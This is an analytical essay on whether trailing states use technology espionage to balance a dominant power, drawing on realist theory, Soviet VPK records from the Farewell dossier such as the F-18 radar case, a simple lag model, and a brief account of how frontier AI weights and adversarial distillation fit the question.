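# Technology espionage as a way of balancing a dominant power

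## The question and the terms it needs

Technology espionage is the secret or unauthorised acquisition of another country's technical knowledge or equipment, by or for a state. In a well-documented case from the late Cold War, Soviet engineers worked from stolen documents on the American F-18 fighter's fire-control radar, which finds targets and directs weapons at them. According to the Pentagon white paper *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985), the documents became the technical basis of new radars for the latest Soviet fighters, and Soviet officials estimated that this saved about five years and 35 million rubles. The white paper drew on internal Soviet records that a KGB agent had passed to French intelligence, as Michael Weisskopf reported in *Soviet Radar Allegedly Stolen From U.S.* (1985).

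The Soviet Union trailed the United States in electronics and used theft to narrow the gap. International relations scholars have a general explanation for why a trailing state would want to narrow such a gap, which raises the question of whether theft is the usual way to do it, and whether it is a cheap one. Artificial intelligence has given the question new interest because the most valuable part of an AI system is a computer file, which a thief can copy more easily than a jet engine.

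### Why a large lead worries other states

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, start from the premise that no authority above states can protect them from one another. A government therefore has to consider what a stronger state could do, whatever that state currently intends. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that weaker states will worry about a dominant power's future conduct even while it behaves with restraint. In his view, good intentions do not remove this worry, because a powerful state defines peace and justice to its own liking and others may want something else.

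A state balances when it acts to offset the power of a stronger state that could threaten it. Internal balancing means raising its own economic, military or technical strength, for instance by taxing more and building submarines. External balancing means forming or strengthening alliances. Parent and Rosato (2015) found in *Balancing in Neorealism* that great powers have relied mainly on internal balancing over the past two centuries.

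Internal balancing can take several forms. Dall'Agnol (2022), in *From Offsetting to Emulation*, distinguished them by drawing on Resende-Santos's *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), a book on why countries imitate one another's military systems. A state that innovates makes radical changes of its own in how it organises and fights. A state that offsets adds more of the troops, arms or money it already has. A state that emulates copies the leading state's successful weapons, methods or institutions, legally or illegally. On the largest scale, emulation means restructuring a whole military over years or decades, which is a much bigger undertaking than obtaining a blueprint.

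Espionage can serve emulation, but it also has other uses. Soviet designers used the F-18 documents to build a comparable radar, which is emulation. They also used them to write specifications for equipment to counter the American radar. A state that learns how to jam a rival's weapon offsets some of that rival's strength without copying anything.

Preponderance is a lead so large that no single rival can match the leading state. When it holds across the whole international system, scholars call it unipolarity. In *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth described the world after the Cold War as unipolar because the United States had military, economic, technological and geographical advantages all at once. During the Cold War, by contrast, two strong states constrained each other, as Waltz noted. So although the Soviet Union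 trailed in much of technology, it did not face preponderance in the full sense.

The Soviet Union did not trail the West in every field. The Office of the Secretary of Defense rated Soviet technology about equal to Western technology, or slightly better, in the materials, explosives and sensors used in tanks, artillery and anti-aircraft missiles. An explanation that relies on the Soviet Union trailing therefore needs to specify the field and the date.

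### What counts as technology espionage

The definition depends mainly on permission. A state that buys a machine openly from a willing seller, with any export licence the seller's government requires, has made a legal purchase. Under a licensing agreement, the owner of a design sells the right to manufacture it, and often hands over drawings and sends people to teach the buyer's staff. Open publication covers journals, conference papers and public databases, which anyone may learn from. Reverse engineering means taking a finished product apart to work out how to make another one. It is not espionage if the engineers bought the product lawfully, though it may infringe a patent or breach a contract.

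Governments use these routes side by side, often through the same officials. The Soviet Military Industrial Commission (VPK), which was in charge of acquiring Western military technology, compiled lists of wanted items and passed them to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), the foreign trade ministry and the Academy of Sciences. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that about 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents these collectors obtained each year were unclassified. Reports by NASA and its contractors were the most important unclassified source on aerospace. The GRU also obtained useful material on circuit design from an international radar conference.

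Unauthorised material was still the more valuable part of what the Soviet Union acquired, though it was the smaller part. Of the acquisitions that Soviet officials rated most significant for military research, about 76 per cent were probably classified, embargoed or under some other Western government control. When a government credits a saving to foreign technology, espionage may therefore account for a great deal of it or very little, and nobody can tell which without a breakdown by source.

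Some cases lie on the border between reverse engineering and espionage. Most Soviet integrated circuits were copied from Western ones, and the copy of Intel's 8080A microprocessor even carried a version of the American part number. Engineers who copy a chip that anyone may buy are reverse-engineering it. But Weisskopf reported that Western businessmen also falsified export licences and set up dummy firms to smuggle controlled chip-making equipment to the Soviet Union. Such smuggling is unauthorised, and it counts as espionage when done on a state's behalf, even if no spy is involved.

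### From a stolen document to a working product

A country's absorptive capacity consists of the skills, suppliers and equipment needed to turn acquired knowledge into a working product. Someone who copies a good bakery's recipes, for example, still needs staff who can bake, a miller who supplies the right flour, and an oven that holds its heat.

Even with all of that in place, the first batches may fail, because the bakers at the original shop judge by touch when the dough has rested long enough, and none of them ever wrote down how. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and that documents do not record. How useful a theft is depends on how much of this knowledge the thief already has. Photographs of the recipe book could be very useful to a rival baker with twenty years' experience, who may already have most of it, but almost useless to a novice, who has none and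 cannot learn it from the book.

The Soviet difficulty was largely in engineering. The Office of the Secretary of Defense found no deficiency in Soviet basic research and applied science, but it saw a weakness in turning advanced devices into military hardware that factories could produce in large quantities. It expected the problem to get worse for microchips. Copying a complex circuit meant tracing hundreds of thousands of connections, understanding how they fitted together, and mastering the processing steps used in production. A patient engineer with a microscope can trace the connections, but there is far less evidence of the processing steps in the finished chip, and much of the skill they require is tacit.

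### What a frontier AI model consists of

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its main component is a very large set of learned numbers, called the model weights. When a user types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a likely next fragment of text. It then repeats the process for the fragment after that. Developers start with largely arbitrary weights, and an automatic procedure adjusts them a little at a time to improve the predictions.

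That procedure, with all the choices that go into it, is the training method. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, described its two phases in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous datasets that include much of the public internet. In post-training, the developers refine it. They may have it imitate particularly good solutions to problems, or give it hard problems whose answers can be checked and reward it for solving them. The training data are separate from the method. Some are public, and some are proprietary, such as solutions that a company has paid experts to write.

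All of this runs on specialised chips. Training a frontier model takes a great many of them for weeks or months. Running the finished model also takes chips. The computing power needed for this, called inference compute, grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

Stealing each of these parts would give a thief something different. The weights are the finished product, stored as a file, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without knowing how it was made. The file does not show which data the developers used or which approaches they tried and dropped, so the thief would still lack much of what it takes to build the next model. The training method is closer to a blueprint, and a thief who had it would still need to find the data and pay for the training. Part of the method is also tacit knowledge, held by engineers who have dealt with failures during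 long training runs. Chips are physical goods, which a state has to buy, smuggle, rent or manufacture. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and taking one of these open-weight models is use of published material, not theft.

Distillation transfers ability from one model to another without copying the weights. A developer puts questions to one model and trains another on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models, often to make a smaller and cheaper version of a large one. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the new model can learn to imitate the steps. A developer can also have the stronger model clean up a dataset or grade the weaker model's attempts.

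Adversarial distillation means training one's own model on answers obtained from a rival's model at scale and without permission. It does not involve taking the rival's weights, so the security measures that guard those weights do not stop it. A developer using this method still needs its own model and the chips to train it, but the rival's computers generate the answers.

CNAS treated adversarial distillation and industrial espionage as separate channels, and defined adversarial distillation to include extraction for any entity under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. That definition covers a private company that copies a competitor purely for profit. Technology espionage, as defined above, covers such a company only if it acts for the state, which is often hard to establish from outside.

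### Three claims in one idea

The idea that technology theft is a trailing state's usual and cheap way of balancing a dominant one combines three claims, about the motive for theft, its cost and its effect.

The claim about motive is that states steal technology because they trail. A single state that trailed and stole does not show that trailing was the reason. Intelligence services with targets to meet and companies seeking profits have reasons to steal whatever the distribution of power. Soviet officials compared every major project with the best Western technology before approving it, which gave designers a standing reason to ask for Western documents. The Soviets also kept using Western technology in armour, where the Office of the Secretary of Defense judged them already level or ahead. A proper test would compare many states over time to see whether theft rises as a state falls further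 behind and declines as it catches up, and how much the leader steals.

The claim about cost is that stealing technology is cheaper than inventing it. The 35 million rubles in the F-18 case are an estimate of what the Soviet Union avoided spending on research and development. A full comparison would also count the costs of stealing and using the technology, including the collectors, the payments they made and the factories that had to absorb the result. In the late 1970s the VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year to buy single items of Western hardware and documents. A state may also be able to buy a licence instead of stealing or inventing the technology.

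The claim about effect is that theft narrows the gap in power. Part of that gap is lag, the time a follower takes to reach a level of capability the leader has already reached. Weisskopf reported the Pentagon's estimate that smuggled equipment had helped cut the Western lead in microelectronics from ten years to four. But power also depends on a state's wealth, its allies, how many weapons it can build and how well its forces use them, so a state can shorten its lag in one technology and still fall further behind in these other respects.

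Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A government may steal out of fear of a dominant power and get nothing useful, which would support only the claim about motive. It may spend more on stealing a design than its own laboratories would have spent developing it, and still think the money well spent because it got the design sooner. A company may copy technology for profit and strengthen its country without intending to balance any other power.

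The low cost of espionage is also distinct from its effect on power. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that Western documents took years off Soviet research projects, but that the basic time for fielding advanced weapons stayed about the same. By that account, the Soviet Union gained power more from better weapons and from resources freed for other projects than from fielding weapons sooner.

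The effect is also the hardest of the three to observe, because it must be measured against what would have happened without the theft. The same officials thought the Soviet Union could not reduce its dependence on Western technology without letting the gap widen. If they were right, espionage could have done a great deal to keep the gap from widening, even if the gap stayed the same for a decade.

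## What balancing theory predicts about theft

### From anarchy to imitation

The best-known modern version of balancing theory comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz assumed little about states except that all of them want at least to survive and some may want to dominate the rest. His argument depends mostly on anarchy, the realists' word for the lack of any authority above states. A state under attack has no police to call, so it has to provide for its own safety. Waltz called this a self-help system.

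Governments therefore fear stronger states, and can respond with internal or external efforts. Waltz considered internal efforts more reliable, since a government can judge its own forces better than the strength and loyalty of a coalition. He later added that competition is more complicated among several great powers than between two, because several powers are less certain how their strengths compare.

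States that fall behind in military methods tend to lose wars and influence, so governments watch what works for others. Waltz expected rivals to copy the military innovations of the most capable and inventive state, which would make their weapons and even their strategies look alike. He compared them to firms in a market, where a company that ignores a competitor's better production method risks bankruptcy.

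This argument gives a trailing state a reason to obtain the leader's technology, but it does not predict whether the state will buy, copy or steal it. Much of the imitation in the evidence was legal. João Resende-Santos's book on military emulation covers Argentina, Brazil and Chile in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Chile had taken territory from Peru and Bolivia in a war that ended in the early 1880s, and it had a border dispute with Argentina. It hired German officers from 1885 and rebuilt its army on the German model. Argentina then brought in German instructors, and Brazil hired a French mission after the First World War. Resende-Santos argued that states emulate faster and more thoroughly when the threat is more severe, and that they choose the model with the best record in war. The German army had defeated France in 1870–71, and copying a proven system spared a threatened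 state the time and risk of inventing one.

The South American governments did this openly, through contracts with foreign officers and arms makers. They were under the kind of pressure that might lead a state to steal, but they bought instead because they had willing sellers. If Resende-Santos is right about the effect of threats, theft should be most common where a state feels seriously threatened and the leading power refuses to sell it what it wants.

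For Parent and Rosato, too, internal balancing means both arming and imitation. The great powers they studied consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. Following Waltz, they argue that great powers prefer this to alliances because a state controls its own army, whereas an ally may stay out of a war. This is good evidence that great powers copy one another, but it covers which advances spread rather than how each state obtained them, so it does not show that theft was the usual method.

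The theory is hard to test. Waltz sometimes said that he was explaining why balances of power form and made no claim about any particular state's policy. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, objected that on this reading nobody could apply the theory to a specific case or easily prove it wrong. They set the reading aside because Waltz had also said that he expected states to balance against the United States. But he gave no date, so even many years without balancing may not refute his prediction. In a 2018 exchange of letters with Rosato and Parent about balancing research, Davide Fiammenghi asked scholars to restate Waltz's hypotheses in a form that evidence could refute, and to study how a state's size and geography alter the pressures on it.

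Realists also disagree about whom states balance against, so they should make different predictions about theft. Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory adds perceived intentions to power, so a country that regards the United States as friendly has little reason to steal American weapons designs for the sake of balancing, even if it lags far behind. John Mearsheimer's version of the theory covers great powers that share a continent and does not apply to an offshore power such as the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth reported that Jack Levy thought few traditional balance-of-power theorists would predict balancing against the United States at all. Proof that a great many countries stole from American laboratories would therefore support Waltz's version far more than Mearsheimer's.

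### Why a very large lead might deter balancing

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Waltz and many others expected new great powers to rise against the United States. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance was durable and peaceful, and that the main danger to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. Wohlforth thought the American lead was too wide for any other state to match soon, and that any state in Europe or Asia that tried would alarm its neighbours long before it alarmed Washington. The neighbours would then balance against it.

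Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *World Out of Balance* (2008) that among states of roughly similar strength, one state's growing lead frightens the others into greater effort to match it. Past a certain threshold the effect reverses, because each further increase in the lead makes matching it harder and less likely to succeed. A government that would otherwise do a great deal for its security may then decide not to try, since a half-completed attempt would provoke the leader's hostility without making the country safe.

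In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century* (2016), Brooks and Wohlforth applied the argument to China and gave three reasons why it would take much longer to catch up than earlier rising powers had. Unlike those powers, China was far behind the leading state in technology. The American military lead was also much larger than the leads earlier challengers had faced. Finally, wealth had become harder to turn into military strength. Their example was the Soviet Union, which could meet its military challenges in the mid-twentieth century by massively increasing raw industrial inputs but no longer could by the 1980s. They placed China in a class by itself, above Germany, Japan and Russia but far below the United States.

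A reply to Brooks and Wohlforth published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued that their own preferred indicators, looked at closely, suggest that unipolarity has already ended. Christopher Layne made a more basic objection in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), arguing that scholars who saw no balancing had wrongly inferred that nobody was trying to become a great power because no new one had emerged. A state can balance for decades before the distribution of power changes, and it can also fail. Espionage, likewise, may go on for a long time without visibly changing the distribution of power.

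Nuno Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) explains a long-lasting lead differently. He argued that the durability of unipolarity depends on the leading state's strategy and on how destructive a war between it and a rising challenger would be. Nuclear weapons would make such a war enormously destructive. A challenger with a secure nuclear arsenal can already deter an invasion, so it has less need to match the leader in aircraft or submarines. If Monteiro is right, cheaper fighter designs would not necessarily lead a nuclear-armed state to balance more, because expense was not its main reason for holding back.

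### What theft can make cheaper

Cost, by contrast, is central to Brooks and Wohlforth's argument, so theft could weaken that argument by making balancing less costly. How much theft lowers the cost depends on the obstacle. It can directly reduce a technological deficit, because designs and test results are information. It does little about the size of the leader's forces, because a state that has stolen the plans of an aircraft carrier still has to build the carrier, train the crew, and do the same again for the next one. Its effect on converting wealth into military strength is somewhere in between. Stolen documents may spare engineers some dead ends, but Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli have argued that weapons have become much harder to copy because they have grown more complex.

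Some invented figures illustrate how limited the saving may be. Suppose matching a rival's air force would cost 100 billion dollars: 30 billion to develop aircraft and 70 billion for factories, bases, pilots and the aircraft themselves. If espionage halved the development cost, after paying for the spies, the total would fall to 85 billion. A government that had narrowly decided against spending 100 billion might now go ahead. One that could raise only 50 billion still could not match the air force, though it might use the stolen knowledge for something more modest, such as a better anti-aircraft missile.

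Computer networks have made stealing technology cheaper. *Great Power Cyberpolitics and Global Cyberhegemony* (2025) describes operations in cyberspace as cheap, easy to deny and less likely to escalate than conventional force, and argues that theft of military data could shift the balance of power between states. Its main example is China's attempts to steal data on the American F-35 fighter, which it says arguably aimed to speed up Chinese development and erode American superiority. Establishing how much power China gained would require evidence about the resulting aircraft.

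The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron gave a more general reason to think followers have it easier. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), a collection of essays on European industrialisation, he argued that a backward country can draw on a backlog of techniques that others have already invented. The more backward the country, the larger the backlog, and the faster its industry may grow once growth begins. Economists call this the advantage of backwardness. Gerschenkron did not think the advantage came automatically. Late developers lacked things that had helped Britain industrialise, such as accumulated private capital, and needed substitutes. Large investment banks served as a substitute in Germany, and the state did in Russia, which was poorer.

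Applied to weapons, Gerschenkron's argument implies that a state far behind has the most to gain from each theft, because almost everything the leader has would be an improvement. But a state far behind also usually has the weakest suppliers and the fewest experienced engineers. The gains from theft may therefore be greatest for a state in the middle, which is far enough behind to find the leader's designs useful and advanced enough to build from them.

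A leader that feels threatened also has reasons to keep its backlog closed. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a technology leader and a laggard that may come into conflict. Each country has resources R and a level of technology α, which together give it effective resources of αR. The leader first decides whether to offer its technology, and the laggard decides whether to accept it. Each country then divides its effective resources between "guns", meaning arms, and "butter", meaning everything it consumes. With probability σ there is peace, and each country keeps its own butter. Otherwise there is conflict, and the countries use their guns to compete for shares of all the butter.

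When the laggard gets better technology, total output rises, which benefits both countries, but both also spend more on arms. In the model, the laggard always gains on balance. The leader can lose if the technological gap is wide and conflict is likely, because the laggard then puts much of its new capacity into arms. When it would lose, the leader refuses the transfer, and the laggard may stay in what Camacho and colleagues call a low-technology trap. The trap is more likely when the laggard has little capacity to absorb advanced technology.

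In the model, a laggard in the trap may be tempted to steal because theft does not require the leader's consent. But it would still have difficulty using what it stole, so the countries to which leaders are least willing to transfer technology may be among those that would gain least from stealing it. The leader could also offset part of the laggard's gain in relative power by arming more.

Camacho and colleagues tested their predictions on patents that inventors registered across borders between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of conflict. Patent flows from leaders to laggards were lower than other flows where there was conflict, a wide technological gap and weak absorptive capacity in the laggard. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and patents measure only one channel of legal transfer. It supports the idea that legal transfer declines under these conditions,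 but it cannot show whether theft replaces it.

### Whether theft counts as balancing

Theft can strengthen a trailing state without being an act of balancing. Political scientists argued over a similar question of definition in the early 2000s, when no military coalition had formed against the United States but several governments were obstructing its policies. T. V. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, distinguished hard balancing, which relies on arms build-ups and formal alliances, from soft balancing, which relies on limited diplomatic coalitions that implicitly threaten stronger action. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, described how governments could use international institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to delay and frustrate American plans without directly challenging American military preponderance. He warned that this could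 become the basis for hard balancing if the United States continued its aggressive unilateral policies. The standard example of soft balancing was French, German and Russian opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Brooks and Wohlforth replied in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* that governments obstruct one another for many reasons. France withdrew from NATO's military command in the 1960s and bought up large amounts of American gold, yet it remained on the American side in the Cold War. They count an action as balancing only if the state would not have taken it had there been no dangerous concentration of power. They set out four other explanations: economic interest, regional security concerns, disagreement over a particular policy, and domestic politics. They then examined the opposition to the Iraq war, Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme, Russia's partnerships with China and India,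 and military cooperation within the European Union. They found no evidence in any of these cases that fear of American power had influenced the other major powers' actions.

Stealing a weapons design resembles hard balancing more than soft, since its purpose is usually to increase military strength. The theft is secret, but so are many weapons programmes. Theft of civilian technology is harder to classify. Layne used the term economic prebalancing for the policy of a state that is too weak to compete militarily and first tries to close the economic and technological gap. Stealing a process for making computer chips could be part of such a policy. But the concept risks becoming impossible to disprove, because every theft that makes a country richer could count as preparation for a distant military challenge.

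Cyber persistence theory, a recent account of how states compete through computer networks, also takes this broad view. *Great Power Cyberpolitics and Global Cyberhegemony* explains that the theory counts "cyber faits accompli", in which a state acts alone to exploit a rival's weaknesses, as internal balancing. This classification depends on what a state does, whereas Brooks and Wohlforth's test depends on its motive, which the same article notes is difficult to connect to a hidden cyber operation. Their test is stricter, but it is the one that fits the claim that states steal *because* they trail.

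Motives are seldom on record, so analysts have to infer them. They can adapt four kinds of evidence from the dispute over soft balancing.

The state's role is the easiest to check. A government is pursuing a policy, whatever its purpose, if it lists the technology it wants, pays for its collection and distributes the results to weapons designers, as the Soviet VPK did. But if a company steals a competitor's design and later sells the product to its country's army, the state may have benefited without taking part in the theft.

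A state's choice of target is better evidence of its purpose. A balancing state should seek technologies that underlie the leader's military advantage or would help to defeat it, and should take less interest in products that merely sell well. It may, however, steal from a country other than the one it fears. In the 1970s the metallurgist A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from his workplace in the Netherlands, and Pakistan used them in a nuclear programme directed against India. The theft helped Pakistan to balance against a regional rival, not against the Netherlands or the United States.

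The link between a stolen item and power is its military use. This link is clear when a state uses a stolen radar design to build a radar for a fighter. For dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, the evidence should include a military customer or a weapons programme that already needed the item. Without this requirement, even stealing a formula for house paint could count as balancing, because navies also use paint.

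The last kind of evidence, and the most important for the claim about motive, concerns what the state would have done without the threat. A single case rarely provides this evidence, but comparisons can show whether theft rises when the leader becomes more threatening, and whether a friendly state that is equally far behind steals just as much. In the F-18 radar case, the state directed the theft, and both the target and the use were military. It is unclear whether the threat motivated the theft, because Soviet procedure encouraged designers to ask for Western documents on every major project. The procedure itself may have existed because of the Western threat, but settling that would require a comparison with Soviet practice in a period or field where the threat was weaker.

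### A simple model of lag

Whatever the motive, the effect of theft on the gap depends on how long a stolen item remains useful. The following illustrative model, which does not come from the literature, measures the gap as the follower's lag in years.

Suppose the follower trails the leader by L years when it relies on its own work, and both sides advance at the same steady pace, so L stays constant. The follower steals the leader's newest working item. It needs d years to turn that item into a working product of its own, including time to learn how to manufacture it.

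On the day the product works, it is d years behind the leader's technology, so the follower's lag drops from L to d years. The lag then grows by one year every year because the leader keeps advancing while the stolen item stays the same. L years after the theft, the follower's own engineers would have reached the same level without help, so one theft helps for L − d years. If d is equal to or greater than L, the theft does not help at all.

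Suppose the follower steals the newest item every T years, and d + T is less than L. The lag is d each time a stolen item starts working and grows to d + T just before the next one does, so it averages d + T/2. Stealing more often brings the maximum lag closer to d but cannot bring the lag below d. Since d is never zero, theft alone does not give the follower parity.

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, a follower might be 15 years behind in fighter aircraft and need 8 years to turn stolen plans into a working squadron. A single theft would leave the lag unchanged for 8 years. The lag would then fall to 8 years and climb back to 15 over the next 7.

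| Follower's situation (own lag of 15 years) | Time to make an item work | Interval between thefts | Range of the lag | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular theft | 8 years | 60 months | 8 to 13 years | 10.5 years |
| Theft twice as often | 8 years | 30 months | 8 to 10.5 years | 9.25 years |
| Faster absorption | 5 years | 60 months | 5 to 10 years | 7.5 years |

In this example, the follower gains more from absorbing each design three years faster than from stealing twice as often. Stealing more often only gives each stolen design less time to go out of date. Faster absorption also lowers the lag on the day each new aircraft arrives. If the follower stole only once every ten years, there would be gaps with no benefit, such as the one between year 15, when the first stolen design would lose its value, and year 18, when the next would start working.

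The model leaves out several things that could change the result. The leader's pace may vary. The follower may also steal plans while the leader is still developing the aircraft, and would then finish less than d years after the leader. If the leader had 6 years of work left at the time of the theft, a follower that needed 8 years would have its aircraft only 2 years after the leader. It could finish at the same time if it did the remaining work as fast as the leader, although a follower with weaker engineers and suppliers would usually struggle to do so. The lag also doesn't measure how many aircraft each side has, so a follower 8 years behind may have one modern squadron where the leader has fifty.

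Copying could also slow the follower's own work if it takes the best engineers away from original design. Suppose the follower's own programme advances by only 0.8 years for every year that passes. The lag in its own designs would grow from 15 years to 17 within a decade. Regular theft would still hold the actual lag between 8 and 13 years, but the follower would fall back further if the theft stopped, so it would depend more on espionage the longer it used it.

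The opposite happens if the thief also learns how to design. Suppose its engineers work out from the stolen material why the leader chose one wing shape over another, or acquire the leader's test methods, and their own programme speeds up to 1.5 years of progress per year. The follower's own lag shrinks by half a year annually. It would fall below 8 years after 14 years and, if the faster pace lasted, reach zero after 30. The pace probably would not last, because Gerschenkron's backlog shrinks as the follower catches up, and the follower would have to solve problems that nobody has solved before. Still, in the model, only this kind of learning can close the gap permanently.

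Learning also makes later thefts less valuable. Once the follower trails the leader by no more time than it needs to absorb a stolen design, it gains nothing by copying a finished aircraft. A state may therefore steal less as it catches up, even if it fears the leader as much as before, so a decline in theft would not by itself show that the state had stolen out of fear.

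## What Soviet records say about savings and limits

Soviet records are unusually good evidence on whether stealing technology is cheap, because the government put ruble values on what it obtained. The Military Industrial Commission (VPK) compiled these figures. Its members were the ministers responsible for aviation, missiles, electronics and the other main defence industries, and they oversaw the development and production of every Soviet weapon.

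### From a designer's request to a yearly report

Requests for foreign technology usually came from the design bureaus that developed weapons for the ministries. The VPK turned requests from 12 industries into lists of formal requirements, which named the item, the ministry that wanted it and the agency assigned to get it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense published three examples. In the mid-1970s the ministry responsible for large computers asked for technical documents on IBM's 370 series, and the VPK gave the job to the KGB. Three ministries jointly asked for memory components for a cruise missile's computer, a type of machine that Soviet engineers had struggled to make reliable. In the early 1980s the electronics ministry wanted an American machine for testing memory chips, to copy and to use in its own factories.

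The VPK paid for its purchases from its yearly fund of half a billion rubles. The KGB, the GRU, at least four other Soviet agencies and the intelligence services of Eastern Europe collected technology for it. Economists have since linked East Germany's thefts to productivity in East German industry. Some of the collecting was improvised. In *The Farewell Dossier*, Gus Weiss described a Soviet visitor to Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Weiss worked on technology policy in Washington in the 1970s and later joined the National Security Council staff.

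The State Committee for Science and Technology processed the incoming material and monitored how the defence industries absorbed it. The ministries then judged how useful the material had been. The VPK used their evaluations to compile a yearly report for the Soviet leadership. The report gave the number of documents and samples obtained, the number of requests met and the gross savings in rubles. The VPK also sent copies to the headquarters of the collecting agencies.

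The intelligence services and their East European partners met 60 to 70 per cent of the requests that the VPK counted as fully satisfied in the late 1970s, and about 90 per cent of the satisfied requests that Soviet officials rated most significant. Those most significant requests made up only 5 to 10 per cent of the satisfied total, or roughly 175 to 350 over five years.

### How the figures reached the West

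Vladimir Vetrov, whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, was an engineer in the KGB's Directorate T, where he evaluated the science and technology its officers collected abroad. According to Weiss, he supplied French intelligence with photographs of 4,000 KGB documents, including summaries of the directorate's goals, achievements and unmet requests. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. Soviet police later arrested Vetrov for stabbing a fellow KGB officer to death, and investigators discovered his spying. The Soviet authorities executed him in 1983.

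The American government published the information from these papers in the white paper of September 1985, as the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* confirmed. The Pentagon released the white paper, but the CIA directed the study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985). Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at this in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985), telling an acquaintance that he might find the paper's "graphics and style familiar". The public figures are therefore Soviet claims that American intelligence analysts selected, converted into dollars and explained.

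Copying also corrupted some numbers. In one scan of the white paper, the share of the most significant acquisitions that were under Western government control appears to be 76 per cent. The cleaner copy that Gates enclosed with his letter gives about 70 per cent, as do the National Academies, so 70 is almost certainly right.

### What the VPK counted

During the 1976–80 five-year plan, the VPK recorded over 3,500 requests as fully met. Its collectors brought in more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and over 400,000 technical documents. Soviet industry used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents to improve weapons and military equipment. The rest may have had other uses, but the proportions suggest that much of what the collectors gathered contributed little.

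According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the agencies fully or partly met about a third of the outstanding requests each year. Weiss put the success rate of the KGB's technical collectors much higher, at two-thirds to three-quarters. The two figures may be compatible, because an agency that meets a third of its open requests each year and keeps trying for the rest will have met about 70 per cent of any one year's list after three years. Weiss's figure also covers only the KGB, while the lower one covers every agency.

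The ministries credited the programme with saving 1.4 billion rubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980. Annual savings doubled over that period, to roughly 400 million rubles in 1980. The ministries counted each saving only in the year they acquired the technology, and they included mainly the cost of work they had avoided, such as salaries and some testing.

Western technology also helped virtually all Soviet military research projects, more than 4,000 a year in the late 1970s and more than 5,000 a year in the early 1980s, but the test for having helped was loose. In several thousand projects a year, the benefit was a higher technical level, which could mean a better component or manufacturing method. Foreign material removed or shortened a stage of research in more than a thousand projects, started several hundred new ones, and changed the technical approach in only about a hundred. Soviet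 officials valued these changes of approach most, because they kept engineers from spending years on a design that would not work.

The benefits were also uneven. Savings of 1.4 billion rubles over five years come to 280 million a year, or an average of at most 70,000 rubles for each of the 4,000 or more projects. The F-18 radar documents saved 35 million rubles, about 500 times as much. They described signal-processing methods that Soviet engineers could build into their own radar. The white paper called this one of the most successful exploitations of Western technology ever, so it is a poor guide to what a typical theft achieved. Polish intelligence had a similar success with William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft. His material saved the Soviet Union about five years and several tens of millions of rubles, though this estimate may overlap with the F-18 figure if some of his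 documents concerned the same radar.

The best-known Soviet theft, of American atomic bomb designs in the 1940s, happened long before these accounts began. Soviet scientists tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage saved them only a year or two, because they still had to find uranium and produce plutonium.

The industries that received the most material did not save the most money. The electronics industry received the most equipment, over 6,000 pieces, but came fourth in rubles saved. The chemical industry received almost 4,000 pieces and was not among the top four. The ministry responsible for armour and electro-optics saved the most, almost a fifth of the total. The Soviet Union was already about level with the West in tanks and artillery, so it may have gained most where its engineers were strong enough to use what they received.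 This fits the idea that absorptive capacity matters more than the number of thefts. However, much of the ministry's saving may have come from electro-optics, which includes night sights and laser guidance, rather than from armour.

### Why the savings do not show that theft was cheap

The VPK's fund of half a billion rubles a year comes to 2.5 billion over five years, so at first sight the programme cost far more than the 1.4 billion it saved. The table gives the main amounts in rubles and in 1980 dollars.

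| Amount | Rubles | 1980 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for purchases each year | 0.5 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Reserved over five years, at that rate | 2.5 billion | 7 billion |
| Research costs saved, 1976–80 | 1.4 billion | about 2.2 billion |
| Research costs saved in 1980 alone | 400 million | 640 million |
| Research costs saved by the F-18 documents | 35 million | 55 million |

The figure 1.4 billion is both the dollar value of one year's reserve and the ruble value of five years' savings. The American analysts valued a ruble at about $2.80 when it bought Western goods and about $1.60 when it paid for Soviet research. One year's reserve was therefore less than twice the average annual savings in rubles but about three times the average annual savings in dollars.

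The larger problem is that the fund was a reserve, so the VPK may not have spent all of it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense described it as money kept for "potential collections", and the VPK met only about a third of its requests each year. If the VPK spent a third of the money, a share chosen only for illustration, the programme would have cost about 830 million rubles over five years and saved about 570 million more than it cost. If the VPK spent the whole reserve, the programme lost 1.1 billion.

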